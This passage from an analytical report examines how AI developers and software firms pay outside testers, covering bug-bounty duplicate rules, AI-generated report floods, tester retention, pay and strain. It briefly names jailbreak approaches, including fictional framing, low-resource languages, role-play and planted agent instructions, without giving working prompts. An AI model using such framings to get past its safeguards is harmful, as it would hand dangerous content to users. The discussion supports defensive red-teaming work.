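When the group grows from five testers to 20, the developer more than doubles its chance of hearing about the flaw and still pays at most $25,000, however many people join. But each tester's expected pay falls by almost half, and a tester in the group of 20 who finds the flaw has only a 44% chance of getting paid. The developer would have to raise the reward to about $46,600 to restore expected pay to what it was with five testers.

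The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that testers are equally skilled, work equally hard whatever the odds, report findings immediately and search independently. In practice, experienced testers are faster, so a newcomer can expect to earn less than average. Testers also give up when expected pay no longer covers their time, which is one reason they move to new programmes.

The independence assumption matters most now that many testers use the same AI tools. If 20 people run the same AI agent, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws. In the extreme case, either all 20 find the flaw or none do. The chance that the developer hears about it is then still only 10%, each tester expects $125, and 95% of finds are duplicates. The first-reporter rule has some merit here, because a tester who searches in an unusual way is less likely to be beaten to a report. But an unusual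 approach may take months to develop, and under this rule the tester earns nothing for that time if the search fails.

### When two AI flaws are the same

In ordinary software, the fix usually shows whether two reports describe the same flaw. If one change to the code resolves both, the second reporter has usually found nothing new. Bugcrowd advises companies to "touch the code (or make a change), pay the bug", meaning that they should pay for any eligible report that causes them to change something.

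This test is much harder to apply to jailbreaks. Suppose one tester gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison by asking for a scene in a novel, a second by asking in Zulu, and a third by doing both. The developer could count three flaws because there are three prompts, two because there are two tricks, or one because the model gives the same recipe each time. All three counts are defensible, but the developer would pay a different number of testers under each.

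The developer could wait until it has retrained the model or added a filter, then retry the later prompts and pay for any that still work. This is the closest equivalent to Bugcrowd's principle, but testers might wait months for their money. A reviewer could also wrongly conclude that the fix had stopped an attack that still works occasionally.

If a prompt works on several companies' models, the flaw is new to each company, so one tester might collect several rewards for it, or different testers might each be the first to report it to a different company. That seems fair, because each company has its own model to fix. The harder case is a jailbreak that was reported against one model and also works on the same company's next model. The company could call the new report a duplicate, but the tester has shown that the company's fix didn't carry over. A programme could avoid this dispute by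 announcing in advance that a report on a new model won't count as a duplicate of a report on an older one.

A program can also set a fixed target. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty pays a prize to the first tester who finds a universal jailbreak, so reviewers don't need to compare methods to pick the winner. However, a later tester who used an entirely different method could miss out on the prize.

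### Who decides, and how to appeal

The company that would have to pay usually decides whether a report is a duplicate, sometimes with help from the platform's staff. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bounty hunters what affected their work, had 159 rate the importance of each factor, and interviewed 24. Communication problems were the most serious challenge. The hunters complained of slow responses, disputes over how companies graded their reports, and poor triage and mediation by the platforms. Most of the 159 raters probably came from a list of people with recent public bug reports, so the results are weaker evidence about people who never had a report accepted.

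A tester who disagrees with a ruling can ask the reviewer to reconsider, and then ask the platform to mediate if it offers mediation. But the company pays the platform, and the main evidence, the earlier report, is usually confidential, so the tester often has to trust the company's claim that someone else reported the problem first.

Companies could do more to prove that a report is a duplicate. They could publish a dated cryptographic fingerprint of each report when it arrives, which would reveal nothing about the contents. If a tester later challenged a ruling, the company could show the earlier report to a neutral reviewer, who could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that it existed by that date, then compare the two reports. For jailbreaks, the reviewer would also need enough access to the model to judge whether both exploit the same weakness.

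### The flood of AI-written reports

A false report used to take some effort to write. An AI system can now produce one in seconds, with plausible technical detail, but checking it still takes time. Suppose someone sends 100 AI-written reports, each with a 1% chance of earning $500. The sender expects to make $500 for perhaps an hour's work. If each report takes half an hour to check, the company spends 50 hours to learn about one flaw on average.

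The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* relays the company's figures for March 2026. HackerOne received 46,947 submissions that month, 76% more than a year earlier, and roughly a quarter were valid and exploitable. At half an hour each, rejecting the other 35,000 or so would take about 110 people working full-time for the month. Many of these reports may have been honest mistakes, and people probably wrote some of them without AI, but reviewers still had to read them.

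Smaller programmes had already begun to close. On 26 January, Daniel Stenberg, the creator of the data-transfer tool curl, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the project would stop paying for reports at the end of the month, ending a bounty it had run since April 2019. He called the decision an attempt to reduce "terror reporting" and, Computing reports, said the "never-ending slop" had become exhausting to manage. The project still wanted to hear about real flaws, and according to CoClaw it returned to HackerOne in February to receive them, without bringing back the bounty.

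The Internet Bug Bounty stopped accepting submissions on 27 March for a different reason. The programme said in its notice that AI-assisted research was finding more flaws, and that the balance between discoveries and open-source projects' capacity to fix them had shifted. Worthless reports couldn't earn anything, because it only paid for flaws that a project's maintainers had already confirmed, fixed and made public. It gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project. When fixing flaws is the bottleneck, most of the money should go to the project instead.

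Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the programme had awarded more than $1.5 million in total, and that Google had stopped accepting AI-generated reports in its open-source programme. The pause affected projects such as Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, which had relied on the programme's funding since 2016. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the volunteer project had no budget for rewards, so it stopped paying them but kept accepting reports.

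Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing and storage software, followed in April. On 13 April, its bounty policy still offered up to $10,000. By 21 April it had "discontinued" all payments, and the next day it changed the wording to "temporarily suspended" and blamed the large number of illegitimate AI-generated reports. Nextcloud promised to keep fixing valid flaws and crediting their finders, and it required testers to reproduce a flaw themselves and prove it with screenshots.

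GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, kept its bounty but tightened the rules in May. It now requires each report to include a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, and it closes reports of problems on its published list of ineligible findings. A report that leads to a small improvement but doesn't show a significant security risk earns GitHub merchandise instead of money.

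In July GitHub went further and split its programme into a public tier and a tier for invited researchers. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that public rewards fell by at least half at every severity level from 27 July, to a fixed $10,000 for critical flaws. GitHub (2026) pays invited researchers $30,000 or more for a critical flaw and $20,000 for a high-severity one. To qualify, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low.

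### Good reports increased too

Stenberg knew of more than 100 good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections in curl, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. heise online's *Due to AI* reports that by April the problem had changed, and he was calling it "High Quality Chaos". Stenberg traces the change to about March, when curl was no longer paying for reports. Ending the payments may have driven away the worst reporters and kept the best, but AI tools were also improving quickly, and curl's experience can't separate the two explanations.

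GitHub welcomes AI-assisted research as long as a person has checked the results. Other companies kept spending more, as the rise in payouts through HackerOne and OpenAI's November increase show. The programmes that stopped paying were mostly run by volunteers or small organisations, which had little money for reviewers. Frontier developers can afford to review far more reports, so the closures don't reliably predict what they will do. They are more likely to follow GitHub, which offers lower public rewards and better terms for proven researchers.

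AI safety programmes also have an advantage in rejecting worthless reports, because a developer can run a submitted jailbreak 100 times and measure how often it works, without having to follow a long argument about computer code. Another model can do a first check of the answers, although the developer may still need a biologist to judge whether a dangerous-looking answer is correct. Duplicates are likely to be the bigger problem, because confirming that a prompt works doesn't show whether the weakness it exploits is new.

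### Remedies and who pays for them

Sharing rewards would leave the first reporter with less money whenever others found the same flaw. If everyone who found a flaw before a deadline split the $25,000 equally, the developer's total payment and each tester's expected pay would stay the same as in the model, but testers would face less risk. In a group of 20, a finder would receive about $11,000 on average, rather than having a 44% chance of $25,000. However, a tester could cheat by reporting the flaw again under a false name, which would increase their share from a half to two-thirds if one other person had found it. The programme would need to verify identities, which is easier in a private bounty than in a public one.

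Testers can also share the risk among themselves by working in teams. Cuevas and colleagues held focus groups with 17 members of the top five teams in the hacking competition, in which more than 18,000 teams solved at least one problem. The teams divided the tasks by speciality, which reduced repeated work. Hacking puzzles have known solutions, so they are easier to divide up than a search for unknown flaws. But a team of jailbreakers could still agree that one member will try other languages while another tries long conversations.

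Paying part of the reward for duplicate reports moves some of the risk from testers to the developer. With 20 testers, paying each later finder 10% of the reward would cost the developer about $2,800 more on average and add $140 to each tester's expected pay. It would encourage some of the same cheating as shared rewards, but the smaller payments make cheating less profitable, and the developer could pay for only the first few duplicates.

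Paying for duplicate reports would give the developer some information. Atefi and colleagues argue that the value of a report depends partly on how likely an attacker is to find the same flaw before someone on the company's side does. If several testers independently report the same jailbreak, it's probably easy to find, and the developer should deal with it soon. If duplicates earn nothing, testers who suspect they're late have little reason to send them, and the developer loses this warning.

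Publishing a list of known issues saves testers from wasted work and has little downside for the developer, unless the list would also help attackers. A developer could safely announce that it knows about role-play jailbreaks in general, but it would have to keep the working prompts for approved testers. But a more general list would let the developer dismiss more new flaws as known. Lists of ineligible findings can also exclude serious problems. GitHub won't normally pay for reports of hidden instructions in material that a user chose to give to an AI tool, because it considers trusting that material to be the user's decision. OpenAI's safety bounty does pay for some attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's agent.

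Limits on submissions burden testers, mainly the most productive ones. A newcomer with one report would hardly notice a limit of three unreviewed reports per person, but someone who had found 30 real flaws with a good AI agent would have to wait to report most of them. If reviewers are slow, the limit also delays repairs of serious flaws. People who send false reports can get around the limit by opening more accounts.

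A deposit makes false reports expensive. Suppose each report requires a $20 deposit, which the company returns if the flaw is real. Someone who sends 100 reports, only one of them valid, loses $1,980, while a careful tester with eight valid reports out of ten loses $40. The company should also return the deposit for valid duplicates, since testers can't tell in advance whether they are first. But $20 is a lot of money in some countries, and a newcomer may not risk it on an uncertain report. Forfeited deposits should go to someone other than the company, which would otherwise profit from rejecting reports.

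Reputation systems penalize poor reports without charging testers money. Nextcloud deducts 10 points on HackerOne for a careless AI-generated report. Node.js has announced a minimum HackerOne "Signal", a score that reflects how accurate a person's past reports were. Such measures can reduce invalid reports. About a decade ago, HackerOne reported that invalid submissions had fallen from 54% to around 25% of the total after it introduced accuracy requirements and submission limits.

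They are also the most likely to shut out newcomers, who have no track record. GitHub lets newcomers take part but pays them less. A newcomer who finds a critical flaw earns $10,000, while an invited researcher would earn at least $30,000 for the same discovery. Some of Google's gains after its 2024 reward increase came from productive newcomers, so a programme that discourages newcomers may lose some of its best future testers.

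*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical study of bug bounties, examines when penalties for duplicate and invalid reports help the company. In its model, a company and a group of hackers race to find a single flaw. Each one's chance of finding it first is

*x*ᵢ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ + *d*)

where *x*ᵢ is that competitor's effort, the sum covers everyone in the race, including the company, and *d* represents how hard the flaw is to find. Penalties make hackers spend more time checking their reports and less time searching. This can leave the company worse off if it depends heavily on outsiders and bad reports are rare or cheap to process. Handling bad reports more efficiently helps the company as long as the technology isn't too expensive.

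In 2026 bad reports were common and burdensome for many programmes, which strengthens the case for some penalty. But the model treats duplicates and invalid reports as equally useless to the company. Testers can avoid sending a false report by checking it, but they can't check whether someone has already reported the same problem confidentially, so it makes sense to penalise carelessness but not honest duplicates.

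Automated triage costs the developer money, and testers lose money when it makes mistakes. HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* describes a system that looks for likely duplicates by comparing the type of weakness, the attack text and other details of each report. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* cites research in which software identified duplicates with up to 98% accuracy. If a programme received 1,000 valid reports, including 200 duplicates, and the software was right 98% of the time about both duplicates and originals, it would still wrongly label 16 original findings as duplicates.

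The error rate would probably be higher for jailbreaks, since similar prompts may exploit different weaknesses and very different prompts may exploit the same one. A person should therefore check each suspected duplicate before the programme refuses payment. Automation is better suited to testing whether a jailbreak works. A developer that tests every submission this way could accept reports from strangers, because it would be judging the attack rather than the sender's record.

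## Why testers stay or leave

No published study seems to have followed a group of bounty hunters or AI red-teamers for several years and recorded who quit and why. Researchers have instead used payment records, which list people's successes but not the months when they found nothing, and surveys, which mostly reach people who are still doing the work. Most of this evidence comes from software bounties.

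### A small core and many brief visitors

In *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, Hata, Guo and Babar (2017) compiled the names that 82 software bounty programmes had published by August 2015. After matching different spellings and usernames by hand, they had a list of 2,504 people. About 60% had earned only one reward, and 67% had earned rewards from only one programme. The most active 500 people earned 64% of the rewards.

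Early AI red-teaming was even more concentrated. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to attack its models. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks. If a quarter of that group had left, Anthropic would have lost about as many attacks as if all the other workers had left.

Some of the people counted in the 60% figure had probably just started, and others may have kept searching for years without finding anything else, so the figure doesn't measure how many quit after one success. The list also leaves out everyone who never earned a reward.

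Among the more active people, Hata and his co-authors found specialists, who reported flaws mainly in Chromium and the products of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and a larger group of generalists, who reported flaws to many other companies. The researchers could find email addresses for only nine of the clearest examples, and seven replied, so the survey results are largely anecdotal. The generalists who estimated their time said finding and reporting a flaw took them less than six hours, while the specialists mostly said several days. Two specialists later explained that they worked several hours a week but left their computers searching all the time.

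The specialists were also more likely to say they used the product or liked the organisation behind it. One said feeling appreciated mattered more than the size of the bounty, and another wanted the company to tell them what happened after a report. But one specialist was open to selling flaws on a black or grey market if the price was high enough. Hata and colleagues advise companies to identify their specialists, thank them and keep in touch, and to attract generalists with reasonable rewards.

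### Why bounty hunters move on

A bounty hunter who stays with one programme can usually expect to earn less over time. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne between late 2013 and early 2016. They estimated the expected payoff of searching as

*U*ₖ = *P*ₖ × *R*ₖ

where *k* is the number of flaws a researcher has found, *P*ₖ is how often researchers get as far as a *k*th flaw, and *R*ₖ is their total reward by then. They fitted a curve to each part:

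- within one programme, *k*^−1.85 × *k*^1.40 = *k*^−0.45;
- across all programmes, *k*^−1.05 × *k*^1.24 = *k*^0.19.

Later flaws pay more, but within one programme the difficulty of finding them grows faster than the rewards. By the tenth flaw, the expected payoff falls to about 35% of its starting level for someone who stays with one programme, but rises by about 55% for someone who searches across many. The calculation leaves out researchers' time and expenses because HackerOne's public data don't include them. The data also don't show whether researchers stopped because they ran out of ideas or because they got bored or found a job.

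New programmes pull people away from old ones. In the simplest analysis, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at each existing programme. Discoveries within a programme also slow after its launch. When a programme is ten times as old, the rate has typically fallen to about 40% of what it was.

Maillart and colleagues conclude that companies should put more effort into recruiting new researchers than into keeping those who have already done well. They also suggest alerting researchers to major software updates, which create new flaws to find. They are wary of using a bounty mainly to recruit employees, as Uber did, because people who don't expect a job offer may lose interest.

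Some companies reward outside testers for staying. OpenAI now includes a loyalty bonus in its security bounty, and GitHub reserves its highest rewards for researchers with a record of good findings. These schemes may keep people searching a product after they have found most of the flaws they are likely to find, when a newcomer with different skills would be more useful.

The case for loyalty is stronger in AI. Developers release new models often, and each is partly a new target, so an experienced tester's returns may recover. Someone who knows how the last three models failed can also quickly check whether the same weaknesses remain. And the advice to replace people only works if replacements are available. They usually are for a public website, but there may be only a few biologists with the right speciality who also know how to attack a language model. But a loyalty bonus gives testers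 another reason not to annoy the company that pays it.

### What bug hunters value and resent

Most bounty hunters seem to do the work part-time. More than half of the 159 respondents in the larger of two surveys by Akgul and colleagues spent about ten hours a week or less on bounties. Of the 115 whose incomes the study lists, 90 earned less than $30,000 a year from bounties and 12 earned at least $75,000. Most had been hunting for two years or less, which could mean that people leave quickly or just that the field was growing.

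The respondents rated the importance of each benefit, and the researchers converted the ratings into scores. If two benefits have scores π₁ and π₂, the model estimates the chance that a hunter values the first more highly as

π₁ / (π₁ + π₂)

Money scored 0.191, learning 0.170, enjoyment 0.140, legal safe harbour 0.118 and reputation 0.048. Under the model, these scores imply a 53% chance that a hunter values money above learning and an 80% chance that they value it above reputation. Points and leaderboards look like a poor substitute for money, but opportunities to learn could attract hunters almost as much as money does.

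Private AI bounties often give testers little chance to learn. Of the 24 hunters the researchers interviewed, 18 said they learned from others' public reports. If a developer keeps all successful jailbreaks secret, newcomers have less to study, and testers whose attempts fail may never find out what worked.

Among the challenges, slow or missing replies scored 0.130 and disappointing decisions, such as a lower reward than expected, scored 0.120. Unclear scope, poor support from platforms and duplicate reports scored about 0.08 each. Stress and uncertainty scored 0.062, but mattered more to people who depended on the money. Five interviewees said uncertainty kept them from hunting full-time, and four kept another full-time job for stability. One thought he could earn more than 150,000 a year from bounties but would need savings to cover the gaps between payments.

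These scores rank complaints rather than reasons for quitting. The researchers first asked separately why people left a programme, but combined those answers with the ones about general challenges because the two overlapped so much. People who had left bounty work altogether were also unlikely to take part. Still, companies can fix slow replies without raising rewards, and doing so may be one of the cheapest ways to keep good testers.

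### Professionals and incidental researchers

Wang and colleagues studied Google's 2024 reward increase, counting anyone who had sent the programme a report before it as a veteran. Veterans found a larger share of top-tier and high-merit bugs after the increase, which suggests that the higher rewards redirected them towards more valuable work.

The number of newcomers each month did not rise, but a small group of them found more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of this group had come from Google's other bounty programmes. They may have been more skilled, worked harder because the rewards were higher, or moved from another company's bounty programme.

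Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professional researchers, who treat bug hunting as a major source of income, from incidental ones, who find flaws while using Google's products for other reasons and respond little to higher rewards. They think most participants are incidental, but Google's records didn't show what else people did for a living.

If the productive newcomers came from other companies' programmes, those companies lost some of the testing that Google gained. Similarly, if one AI developer doubles its rewards and attracts ten excellent jailbreakers from a competitor, its model gets more testing, but the total may not change. To increase the total, developers need to persuade skilled people to leave other work, or train new testers.

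### Finding people with rare expertise

AI testing needs a wider mix of people than most software bounties do. Ahmad and colleagues list profession, education, age, location and language among the characteristics OpenAI considers when it assembles a group of red-teamers. Scientists helped the company test whether its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, and other campaigns have needed people who know a region's politics or have legal or medical training.

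Professional bug hunters can switch from one website to another when the rewards change, but virologists are more likely to compare a bounty with consulting, teaching or laboratory work. They may never have heard of the bounty and may not know how to write a jailbreak. Raising the prize from $25,000 to $50,000 might therefore attract several more professional jailbreakers but no virologists. Similarly, a higher reward won't increase the number of fluent Zulu speakers, although it might persuade some of them to learn red-teaming.

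Developers can partly solve this problem by pairing a jailbreaker, who looks for ways past the safeguards, with a biologist, who judges whether the answers are dangerous. But a bounty would then need to pay the biologist even if the jailbreaker failed, or few biologists would agree to wait for a jailbreak.

It's also hard to predict who will take part. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a hacking competition between AI agents and people. The organisers invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, expecting them to want the publicity, but none accepted. One of three invited researchers and one of two invited frontier developers accepted. Three individuals and another start-up got in touch without a targeted invitation. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a programme open only to people its organisers already know will miss some of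 the most willing testers.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with researchers who started red teaming for different reasons. One became interested after seeing anonymous users discuss how to "tame" a chatbot, and others started through competitions. Some wanted to solve technical problems, and one stressed the importance of fixing vulnerabilities after finding them. Testers who care about fixes have less reason to return if a developer never tells them whether their work led to one.

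### Hourly pay and short contracts

Pay for AI red-teaming has risen much since the early crowdwork. Anthropic paid most of its 2022 workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned $15 to $19 an hour or more. In March 2026, Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, advertised $50 to $111 an hour for red-teamers (*AI Security Analyst*, 2026). The work included jailbreaking models, attacking agents and classifying the failures.

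Contracts can be short. Trajectory Labs, which tests unreleased products for a leading AI developer, offered a two-month full-time contract in late 2025 at $50 to $80 an hour, or roughly $17,000 to $28,000 in total. When such a contract ends, the tester has to find other work. At $80 an hour, a contractor would take about 94 hours to earn $7,500, the top reward in OpenAI's safety bounty when it opened, and would be paid whether or not they found anything.

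Biologists can get similar rates for work that isn't specifically red-teaming. Mercor's *biologist* (2026) listing offered $70 to $78 an hour for 20 hours a week. The company's *Biology Expert (PhD)* listing was for 15 to 25 hours a week on an AI safety project, and said projects could end early depending on "needs and performance". Its *Safety Expert* listing was for a standing pool, where suitable work might appear within a week or take several months.

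These are advertised terms, so we don't know what people actually earned or how many came back for a second contract. Even on these terms, hourly pay removes only some of the uncertainty. A contractor who works for two months at $100 an hour and then waits four months for more work earns about as much as someone with a steady job at $33 an hour over the same period. Independent contractors also usually have to arrange their own health insurance and pension.

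Developers also hire testers as permanent staff. In *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, OpenAI advertised for an expert in biological and chemical risks to lead its red-teaming and help develop its biology bounties. An evaluation organisation would want a similar person. If developers pay more, they could gradually hire away the people best able to check their work. Neither developers nor evaluation organisations seem to publish figures on such moves, so it's impossible to say how serious the problem is. Some movement could also be useful, since a former evaluator may improve a developer's own tests, and a developer's former employee may know where those tests are weak.

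### The Sora protest

Some outside testers have worked unpaid. On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's then unreleased video generator, shared that access with the public. Goldman (2024) reports in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that the artists were volunteers protesting what they considered exploitation. OpenAI shut off the access after about three hours.

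According to Tech.co, the group of artists that reportedly leaked OpenAI's Sora had around 20 members and said that hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing for a company worth $150 billion. The compensation included a chance to have their films screened. The group also complained about control over what they could say and claimed that OpenAI wanted only positive feedback made public, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI's Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* reports that their open letter had more than 600 signatures, but people could sign it without having tested Sora.

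OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and artists had no obligation to use the tool or give feedback. The Decoder (2024) quotes a spokesperson saying the company had offered free access and would continue to support the artists through grants and events. This doesn't contradict the claim that the artists received no wages. It's less clear how much of their work was red-teaming. The artists said OpenAI had promised they would be "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", but much of their anger was about being used for publicity.

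The protest shows that a developer can't assume volunteers will leave quietly if they feel used, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's safety red-teamers generally went unpaid. Free access may be enough for an artist who wants to experiment, but a developer that wants a thorough search for faults is asking testers to do work.

### Psychological strain

Red-teamers may also leave because the work distresses them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes red-teaming from content moderation, in which people mainly review material made by others. A red-teamer may have to play a violent extremist or an abuser for hours, persuade a model to produce something horrible, and then describe the result in detail. The paper cites reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and poor sleep among red-teamers.

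Pendse and colleagues base much of their argument on comparisons with other jobs, including acting, conflict photography and content moderation. The evidence on red-teamers themselves is limited and mixed. The same paper notes that participants in an Anthropic study felt positively about their tasks, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) says there was little empirical research on the psychological effects. The strain must also depend on the subject. Trying to get a chatbot to reveal a password is unlikely to affect someone in the same way as repeatedly generating scenes of child abuse.

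Short contracts make it harder for testers to deal with any harm from the work. Contractors often lack the health benefits that employees get, and an NDA can make them reluctant to discuss a disturbing session with friends. A tester whose symptoms appear a month after the contract ends may have no one at the developer to contact.

Some of the most direct evidence on people leaving comes from *Organization Matters*, for which Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Most companies offered no formal psychological support. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and one red team consisted of four part-time interns. Few of the 17 worked for independent testing companies, so their experience may not match that of external testers elsewhere.

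One participant described a team that checked AI-generated pornography. Men who said the work made them uncomfortable moved to other tasks or left, and one resigned after saying it had affected his sex life. Managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they saw as more "stable" and less likely to quit. Low turnover can therefore mean a company has given the work to people who feel less able to refuse it.

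Developers could let testers decline particular subjects without losing the contract, rotate them between disturbing and ordinary tasks, and pay for counselling that continues after the work ends. These measures are easier to provide under a retainer or salary. The people running a bounty programme often don't know how many hours a tester has spent on disturbing material, or that the tester has stopped testing because of it.

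### Paying for a search that finds nothing

A bounty pays nothing for a careful search that finds no flaw, although the result is evidence that the model is safer. Suppose there's a 50% chance that a model has a serious weakness, and that a careful search would find it 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the weakness exists falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

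If a careless search that would find the weakness only 10% of the time finds nothing, the chance that the weakness exists falls from 50% to 47%. A careful search that finds nothing is far more informative, but a bounty pays neither tester.

Anthropic has used unsuccessful searches as evidence in this way. It invited 405 people to its *Constitutional Classifiers* bounty, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and tied payment to how well an attack worked. Participants got some harmful information out of the model, but nobody found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic cited the thousands of hours they had spent as evidence that the filter worked. It had to estimate those hours from usage logs, and its central estimate was 4,720 (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 for each active participant. It is also hard to tell from the logs how much of that time skilled people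 spent on promising ideas. If Anthropic had paid for the time directly, it could have asked testers to record what they tried and why they stopped.

The main forms of pay divide the risk differently:

| Form of pay | When the tester gets paid | Who bears the cost of an empty search | Best use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | After the company accepts a report | The tester | Getting many people to try different ideas | Irregular income and little record of failed searches |
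| Contest prize | After the contest, for winners only | The entrants who don't win | Finding new talent and focusing attention on one target | The work and income stop when the contest ends |
| Retainer | At agreed intervals, for agreed time | Whoever pays the retainer | Keeping scarce experts available and repeating careful tests | The payer has to check the effort and may not renew |
| Salary | Every month | The employer | Long investigations and training new testers | A large commitment to a small number of people |

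A lazy tester on a retainer or salary earns as much as a diligent one, a problem that bounties avoid. A developer could check testers' diligence by leaving a known weakness in a test version of the model and seeing who finds it. The results would also help the developer estimate how often its testers catch a real weakness, which it needs to know to interpret a search that finds nothing. Testers should know that such checks happen, and no one should lose their contract over a single miss.

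### Splitting a $1 million budget

The following example uses invented numbers to show how a developer might divide $1 million a year between retainers and bounties. Retainers pay $100 an hour. Bounties pay $25,000 for each accepted flaw, and a tester finds one every 250 hours on average, so bounties also average $100 an hour. Each tester works 500 hours a year and earns $50,000 on average either way. The example assumes that flaws turn up at random and ignores duplicates, taxes and differences in skill.

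| Split | Tester-hours bought | Testers | Risk to each tester's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bounties | 10,000 on average | 20 | 14% chance of earning nothing, 14% chance of at least $100,000 |
| Half and half, in separate groups | 5,000 through retainers, 5,000 through bounties | 10 in each group | None for the retained group during the contract; as above for the bounty group |
| Half and half, with every tester getting both | 10,000 | 20 | At least $25,000, with a 14% chance of earning no more than that |
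| All retainers | 10,000 | 20 | None during the contract |

In the third arrangement, each tester receives a retainer of $50 an hour plus $12,500 for each accepted flaw. The developer spends the same on average as it would with separate groups, but no tester risks a year without income and all of them still have a reason to look hard for flaws. This seems the best choice for a small group of scarce experts. It's less suitable for testers the developer doesn't know, because it would have to pay them before knowing whether they were any good. A programme could use a public bounty or a contest to find new testers, then offer the best ones a retainer.

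The number of hours a bounty budget buys depends heavily on how testers feel about risk. If they want 25% more on average to make up for the uncertainty, $500,000 buys 4,000 hours instead of 5,000. If they are hobbyists who would be happy with an average of $50 an hour, it buys 10,000. Hobbyists may be a bargain for ordinary jailbreaks, but they can't replace a biologist who has other paid work.

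The developer faces some uncertainty too. It has set aside $500,000 for bounties and expects to pay for 20 flaws, but it could easily have to pay for 25, which would cost $125,000 more than planned. It therefore needs a reserve or a clear rule about what happens when the money runs out.

The arrangements differ most as the model gets safer. If finding a flaw starts to take 500 hours, a bounty tester's average income halves to $25,000 and the chance of earning nothing in a year rises to 37%. Some testers would leave just when the developer most needed to know whether the model was safer or people had stopped looking. Doubling the reward would restore average pay but leave the 37% chance of earning nothing. Retained testers would keep searching on the same terms.

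### What automation leaves for people

AI tools can now do much of the routine work of red-teaming, such as rewriting a known attack thousands of times and checking which versions succeed. OpenAI was already combining human and automated red-teaming in 2024, when Ahmad and colleagues described how people first write a set of attacks and a model then generates many more like them. Testers who can only vary published jailbreaks will find it increasingly hard to get paid.

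In the Chinese interviews, 11 of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate or poorly suited to their needs. One did use ChatGPT to turn a small collection of convincing misinformation into a much larger one, and the rest of the team adopted the method. Ren and colleagues published these findings in 2025. Models have since improved so much that many of the complaints about accuracy are probably out of date.

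HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, discussed more recent figures with Zorz. In the company's 2026 survey of researchers, 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex flaws with higher bounties, and 72% said the fastest-growing category was flaws in business logic, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. These flaws are harder to find automatically because the software may work exactly as its programmers intended. Sprague thinks people still understand how an organisation works, and what a flaw would mean for it, better than AI does, but she declined to predict how long that would last.

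In AI safety testing, people similarly provide judgement and new ideas, and software can then test those ideas on a large scale. A model can generate 10,000 questions about a dangerous pathogen, but the developer may still want an experienced biologist to judge which answers would help someone in a real laboratory. A native speaker may notice that a polite phrase is a threat in a particular town. Someone who works with teenagers may think of a way to misuse a chatbot that nobody has listed.

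Automation strengthens the case for paying testers for their time rather than for each flaw they find. An expert might spend an afternoon describing a new kind of harm, and an automated system might find 200 examples of it overnight. Under a bounty, the expert could earn nothing because they didn't write a working attack, while whoever ran the software collected the reward. The expert could run the software too, but that takes technical skill and money for computing. A retainer could cover both the afternoon's work and the computing costs.

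Automation could also make it harder to train replacements. Newcomers to software bounties often learn to find harder flaws by starting with simple ones. If automated tools find all the simple flaws first, beginners lose the practice and the income. Developers that want skilled testers in five years may have to pay some people while they learn.

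## Dependence on a few platforms

Most bounty hunters work through a platform, a company that connects testers with the organisations that pay them. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are the best-known platforms in the United States, and YesWeHack and Intigriti in Europe. *The platformization of cybersecurity* (Plantin and Hurel, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 people who had managed bounty programmes, all but one of whom had used at least one of these four firms.

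### What a platform does

A platform first helps the client decide which flaws to accept, how much to pay and whether to open the programme to everyone. It then lists a public programme on its website, or invites testers from its database to a private one. It checks testers' identities, screens them against sanctions lists and pays them in their own currencies. For an extra fee, its staff triage reports, and they can also mediate disputes between testers and clients.

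The platform also keeps track records for testers and companies. On HackerOne, a tester's profile shows reputation points, badges and the number of flaws they have reported to each company. A company's profile shows how quickly it responds and how much it pays. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) argues that these records make a difficult kind of trade possible. A company can't judge a flaw's value until it has read the report, and by then it could claim that it already knew about the flaw and refuse to pay. If it does this often, other testers can see that it treats people badly and go elsewhere.

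Clients still do much of the work themselves. The managers in Plantin and Hurel's study recruited testers through social media and private chat groups, visited universities, and explained complicated products to potential testers. One manager had to teach the platform's triage staff to treat researchers more respectfully.

### Why a few firms grow large

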